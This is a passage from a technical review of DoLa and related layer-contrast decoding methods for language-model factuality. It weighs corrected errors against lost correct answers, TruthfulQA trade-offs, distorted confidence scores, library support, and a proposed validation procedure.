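Huang and colleagues report that the best acceptable result was a net gain of two to four answers. Neither of the acceptable Mistral settings in the table gained anything.

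Subtracting layer 20 of Mistral had the largest net gain, six answers, but broke the retention rule. The rule was right to exclude it, because the test used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and real use doesn't. If $a$ is the share of answers that are right under ordinary decoding, the change in accuracy is:

$$\Delta = (1-a) \times \text{recovery} - a \times (1-\text{retention})$$

In the full set of questions, 74.6% of Mistral's confident answers were right. Of every 1,000 such answers, the layer-20 setting would correct about 28 wrong ones and spoil about 60 right ones. The more accurate the model, the harder it is to avoid a net loss. If a model is right 95% of the time, a method that keeps 97% of the right answers has to correct 57% of the wrong ones to keep accuracy the same.

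### Why so few errors were corrected

Huang and colleagues explain the low recovery with a short proof. Let $w$ be the wrong answer, $r$ the right one and $\alpha$ the strength of the subtraction. The gap between their logits after the contrast is:

$$(z_w - z_r) - \alpha\,(z_w^{\text{early}} - z_r^{\text{early}})$$

If the model never learned the fact, a middle layer gives the right and wrong answers about the same logit, so subtracting that layer's logits barely changes the gap between them. By one estimate, the subtraction changes the gap by 0.3 to 0.6, while a confident wrong answer leads by at least 3.8. Middle layers also reportedly often give very low logits to punctuation and word fragments. Subtracting these low logits raises the tokens' scores relative to others, so they can overtake the right answer.

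This fits the low recovery, but it doesn't explain the lost right answers. A confident right answer also has a large lead and should survive for the same reason. The heaviest losses came from subtracting layers 34 and 35 of Qwen, whereas the proof is about middle layers. The 1% retention looks more like a scaling problem. Vectors near the top of a network can be very large before normalization, so their logits might outweigh the final ones even when scaled down to a fifth. Subtracting the normalized version of the same layer at the same strength kept every right answer.

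The test also doesn't quite match DoLa, because Huang and colleagues describe subtracting logits from fixed layers and mention neither the divergence rule nor the plausibility constraint. The constraint would have prevented much of the damage. It excludes any token whose logit is more than 2.3 below the top one, which usually leaves a single candidate at each step of a confident answer.

The same protection makes DoLa nearly useless against confident errors. On average, the right answer's logit was about 10 below the wrong one's in both models. Even when the right answer ranked between second and fifth, its logit was 3 to 10 lower than the wrong one's in 69% of cases. The constraint would have excluded the right answer in all of these, whichever layer DoLa subtracted.

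A larger test covered four instruction-tuned models, with about 600 right and 600 wrong answers for most of them. Huang and colleagues subtracted the layer two below the last and also ran ordinary decoding again as a control. Here a wrong answer counted as eliminated if the model corrected it, hedged or declined to answer. The figures are for the control and then for the contrast:

| Model | Wrong answers eliminated | Right answers kept |
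|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.7% → 6.2% | 99.8% → 99.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% → 5.7% | 100% → 80.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% → 3.4% | 99.7% → 99.0% |
| Tülu 3 8B (a further-trained Llama 3.1) | 0.5% → 2.2% | 98.8% → 98.3% |

The control matters because just rerunning the questions removed up to 3.7% of the errors. Compared with the control, the contrast helped Mistral and Tülu slightly and had no useful effect on Llama. For Qwen, it eliminated 34 wrong answers but also 117 right ones.

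### A combined score can hide false answers

Retention does not measure another kind of loss, in which a model that used to decline a question starts to answer it wrongly. In an example from Chuang and colleagues' paper, LLaMA-33B was asked about the effects of red shoes and replied "I have no comment" under ordinary decoding. With DoLa, it wrote that red shoes make it harder to hide because people notice them easily. The automatic judge scored the first answer as truthful but uninformative and the second as informative but false. The same table shows DoLa correcting the date on which the Declaration of Independence was signed, from July 4 to August 2, so the greater tendency to answer can produce correct answers as well as false ones.

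Yu and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct show the tradeoff on a larger scale. DoLa lowered the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 88.9% to 79.1% and raised the share of informative ones from 42.0% to 66.5%. The combined score, which is the product of these two percentages, rose from 37.3% to 52.6%. A reader who saw only the combined score would think the model had become more reliable.

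The two percentages also allow a rough count of what happened. A false answer nearly always tells the reader something, so assume that the judge marked every false answer as informative. Out of 100 questions, the answers then divide like this:

| Type of answer | Ordinary decoding | DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| True and informative | 30.9 | 45.6 |
| False | 11.1 | 20.9 |
| Uninformative | 58.0 | 33.5 |

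DoLa gave about 15 more good answers and 10 more false ones. If declining to answer counts as zero and a good answer as one, this is an improvement only when a false answer does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a good answer does good. For the two smaller Llama models, the limits are about 1.3 and 1.4. A homework helper might meet this condition, but a system that gives drug doses would not.

The trade-off between truthful and informative answers varies by model. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, DoLa raised the share of informative answers from 76.5% to 91.1% and left the share of truthful ones almost unchanged, at 78.1%. Zhang and colleagues, who developed ActLCD, found that both scores fell for GLM-4, from 64.3% to 59.2% truthful and from 87.3% to 81.8% informative, but rose for Llama-3.1-8B.

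DoLa can reduce the amount of correct information in long answers. Zhang and colleagues also tested it on LongFact, a benchmark that splits a long answer into single claims and checks each one. With DoLa, the share of Llama-3.1-8B's claims that were true rose only from 84.7% to 85.2%, while the number of true claims per answer fell from about 118 to 107. They used only 120 prompts, so small differences may be due to chance.

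### Effects on confidence estimates

Many systems limit the harm from wrong answers by passing uncertain answers to a person. This requires a confidence score that is lower for wrong answers than for correct ones. DoLa changes the probabilities used to compute such scores.

Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025), in *Decoding Uncertainty*, tested the effect on question answering, summaries, translation and code. They discarded each model's least confident outputs first and compared the resulting rise in quality with the rise from a perfect ranking. A score of 100 means that confidence ranks the outputs perfectly. They measured confidence by the probability of the whole output and by the average entropy of its tokens. The first two columns below average their seven scores per model, for ordinary decoding and then for DoLa (the paper prints somewhat lower averages for Llama 2 than its individual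 scores give):

| Model | Ranking by probability | Ranking by entropy | Average entropy on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 24.6 → 23.4 | 18.9 → 14.7 | 0.13 → 0.05 |
| Llama 3 8B, RLHF | 23.6 → 19.7 | 22.4 → 18.0 | 0.80 → 0.41 |
| Zephyr 7B | 30.5 → 30.8 | 26.8 → 25.4 | 0.44 → 0.26 |

The ranking got worse in five of the six comparisons. On TriviaQA, the task closest to DoLa's purpose, no score changed by more than two points, so most of the loss came from other kinds of text.

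The last column is more worrying for factual questions. DoLa made the models look much more certain without making their certainty more informative. Suppose a developer sends answers with an average entropy above 0.5 to a person for review. A typical answer from the Llama 3 model would be reviewed under ordinary decoding but not under DoLa.

Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that DoLa distorts the probabilities by amplifying factual tokens. The plausibility constraint could produce part of this distortion by itself. If the final layer gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 and spreads the remaining 0.1 thinly over hundreds of others, the constraint removes the others and rescales the two to 0.67 and 0.33, which raises the model's apparent confidence without adding any information.

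One remedy is to take the confidence score from the final layer's ordinary probabilities, which DoLa has to compute anyway, but even that score has limits. Huang and colleagues compared six warning signs among answers with at least 0.95 confidence and found that final-layer entropy was the best. Given one right and one wrong answer, it identified the wrong one 69% of the time for Mistral and 73% for Qwen, compared with 50% for guessing.

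### How a wrong layer fails

In the mildest failure, the early readout is flat or only one token passes the plausibility constraint, so the model writes what it would have written anyway. This wastes a little computation and may falsely reassure a team, who may check answers less carefully after switching on a "factuality" method. A benchmark gain that came only from the missing softmax would add to that false reassurance.

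A worse failure is losing a correct answer, which can happen when the early layer already favours it. In free text, one wrong name early in a reply can lead the model to add dates and places that match that name.

A very bad layer choice would probably produce visibly broken text. When Huang and colleagues subtracted the raw layer 35 of Qwen, for example, the right token's typical rank fell from 7th to 4,533rd. A slightly wrong layer is more dangerous because the text still reads well. Chuang and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers to 80 questions for grammar and cohesion, ignoring factual accuracy. DoLa raised the average score out of 10 from 6.4 to 7.0 for LLaMA-7B and from 6.9 to 7.8 for LLaMA-33B, and left LLaMA-65B's at 8.0. This fluency is an advantage, but it also means that a false answer may read as smoothly as a true one. Confidence scores are higher too, so readers and automatic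 filters have little basis for rejecting a false answer.

### Why a tested setting may stop working

Validation shows that a setting worked for one model on one set of questions. It doesn't identify a lasting property of the network, so any change to the system can make the result out of date.

A new model version is the most obvious change, because further training can move the layer where an answer becomes readable. In Qwen3-8B, instruction tuning moved it from just under 90% of the network's depth to 98%, so a layer just past that point in the base model could fall before it in the tuned one. Tuning also raised the number of confident errors from 50 to 1,768 on the same 22,267 questions. A developer who tested only the base model would have seen few of these errors, which matter most. Changing to another model family is riskier still, since DoLa's benchmark gains mostly didn't carry over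 to other families.

The best choice of layers also depends on the task. In Yu and colleagues' tests, DoLa slightly raised the GSM8K scores of the two smaller Llama models with the layer bucket that worked best for GSM8K, but lowered both scores with the bucket reused from TruthfulQA.

A change of language can be more damaging, because the middle layers may predict English words while the model writes in another language. An English test set can't reveal this mismatch, or problems caused by a different batch size or by a software update that changes how the code normalizes early layers.

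### What the library offers

Hugging Face's Transformers library uses ordinary decoding unless the user chooses another method. DoLa used to be a built-in option, but since version 4.56 it has been a separate Hugging Face community add-on. To use it, a developer has to name the add-on, allow the library to run code downloaded from the add-on's page, and choose the candidate layers. Hugging Face's "low" and "high" presets depend only on how many layers the model has, so they are untested starting points for validation.

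The add-on's short example omits DoLa's usual repetition penalty, which the documentation suggests using. It also runs DoLa on Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters, although the description advises against using DoLa on small models such as GPT-2. A developer who copies the example gets working code in a configuration that Chuang and colleagues didn't test.

### A test procedure

The studies above suggest a procedure for using layer contrast in a real system. It is not an established protocol, and the thresholds would depend on the use.

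1. **Fix the system being tested.** Record the model version, prompt, language, task, batch size and version of the decoding code. A result applies only to that combination.

2. **Collect questions with known answers from the intended use.** Run ordinary decoding and sort the replies into right, wrong and declined. Use one part of the questions to choose the layers and keep the rest for the final test.

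3. **Include simpler alternatives.** Run ordinary decoding a second time to see how many answers change anyway. Then try the plausibility constraint and repetition penalty without any contrast, and a fixed layer as well as the dynamic rule. If the constraint and penalty do as well without the contrast, the contrast isn't needed.

4. **Report losses beside gains.** Give retention and recovery, and count how many declined questions became true answers and how many became false ones. Then weight the results by how often each case occurs in real use and by what a mistake costs.

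5. **Test enough answers.** In a sample of 200 right answers, losing six gives a retention of 97%, but the true figure could easily be 94%. To be 95% sure that retention is above 97%, a team can lose at most one answer in 200, or about 20 in 1,000.

6. **Log the layer chosen at every token.** Record the entropy of its readout too, and whether the contrast changed the token. If the rule always picks the edge of the bucket, as Yu and colleagues found, a fixed layer would do the same job. If the readouts are nearly flat, the contrast is probably doing nothing.

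7. **Keep ordinary decoding as the fallback.** Both methods use the same model, so no second one is needed. For important questions the system can write both answers and, if they differ in substance, use the ordinary one or ask a person.

8. **Repeat the test after any change to the items in step 1.** A fall in retention should switch the contrast off until someone has found a new setting.

The comparison in step 7 can show that the contrast changed an answer, but not which answer is right. It also takes about twice as much computation, because the two texts must be generated separately once they differ. ActLCD's trained switch is a more precise fallback because it decides at each token whether to apply the contrast, but it would have to go through the same tests.

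Steps 4 and 6 need no new research tools. Most studies of layer contrast already have both sets of answers, so they could report retention with almost no extra work. Publishing the chosen layers would also show whether a gain came from the dynamic rule or from a layer that rarely changed.

### Where mistakes are cheap

DoLa may still be worth using where a wrong answer does little harm. It needs no training, doesn't change the model's weights and can be turned off with a single setting. Someone brainstorming quiz questions may be happy to get 15 more good answers along with 10 more false ones if they check the facts before using them. The same applies to a first draft that an editor will verify, or to code that has to pass tests before anyone relies on it.

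The results for Mistral are the best argument for trying DoLa, which made the model considerably more informative on TruthfulQA with almost no loss of truthfulness. But changing the prompt may be a simpler way to get part of that benefit. The TruthfulQA prompt includes an instruction to decline when in doubt, so a model that declines often may just be following it. A developer who wants more answers can request them in the prompt, and should compare that change with DoLa before adopting either.

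The case for layer contrast is much weaker where mistakes have serious consequences. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that DoLa relies on the model's existing knowledge and can't correct misinformation learned in training. A system that looks up a trusted document can correct such an error and show the reader where the answer came from. Layer contrast could be added to such a system, but the evidence here doesn't cover the combination, which would need its own retention test.
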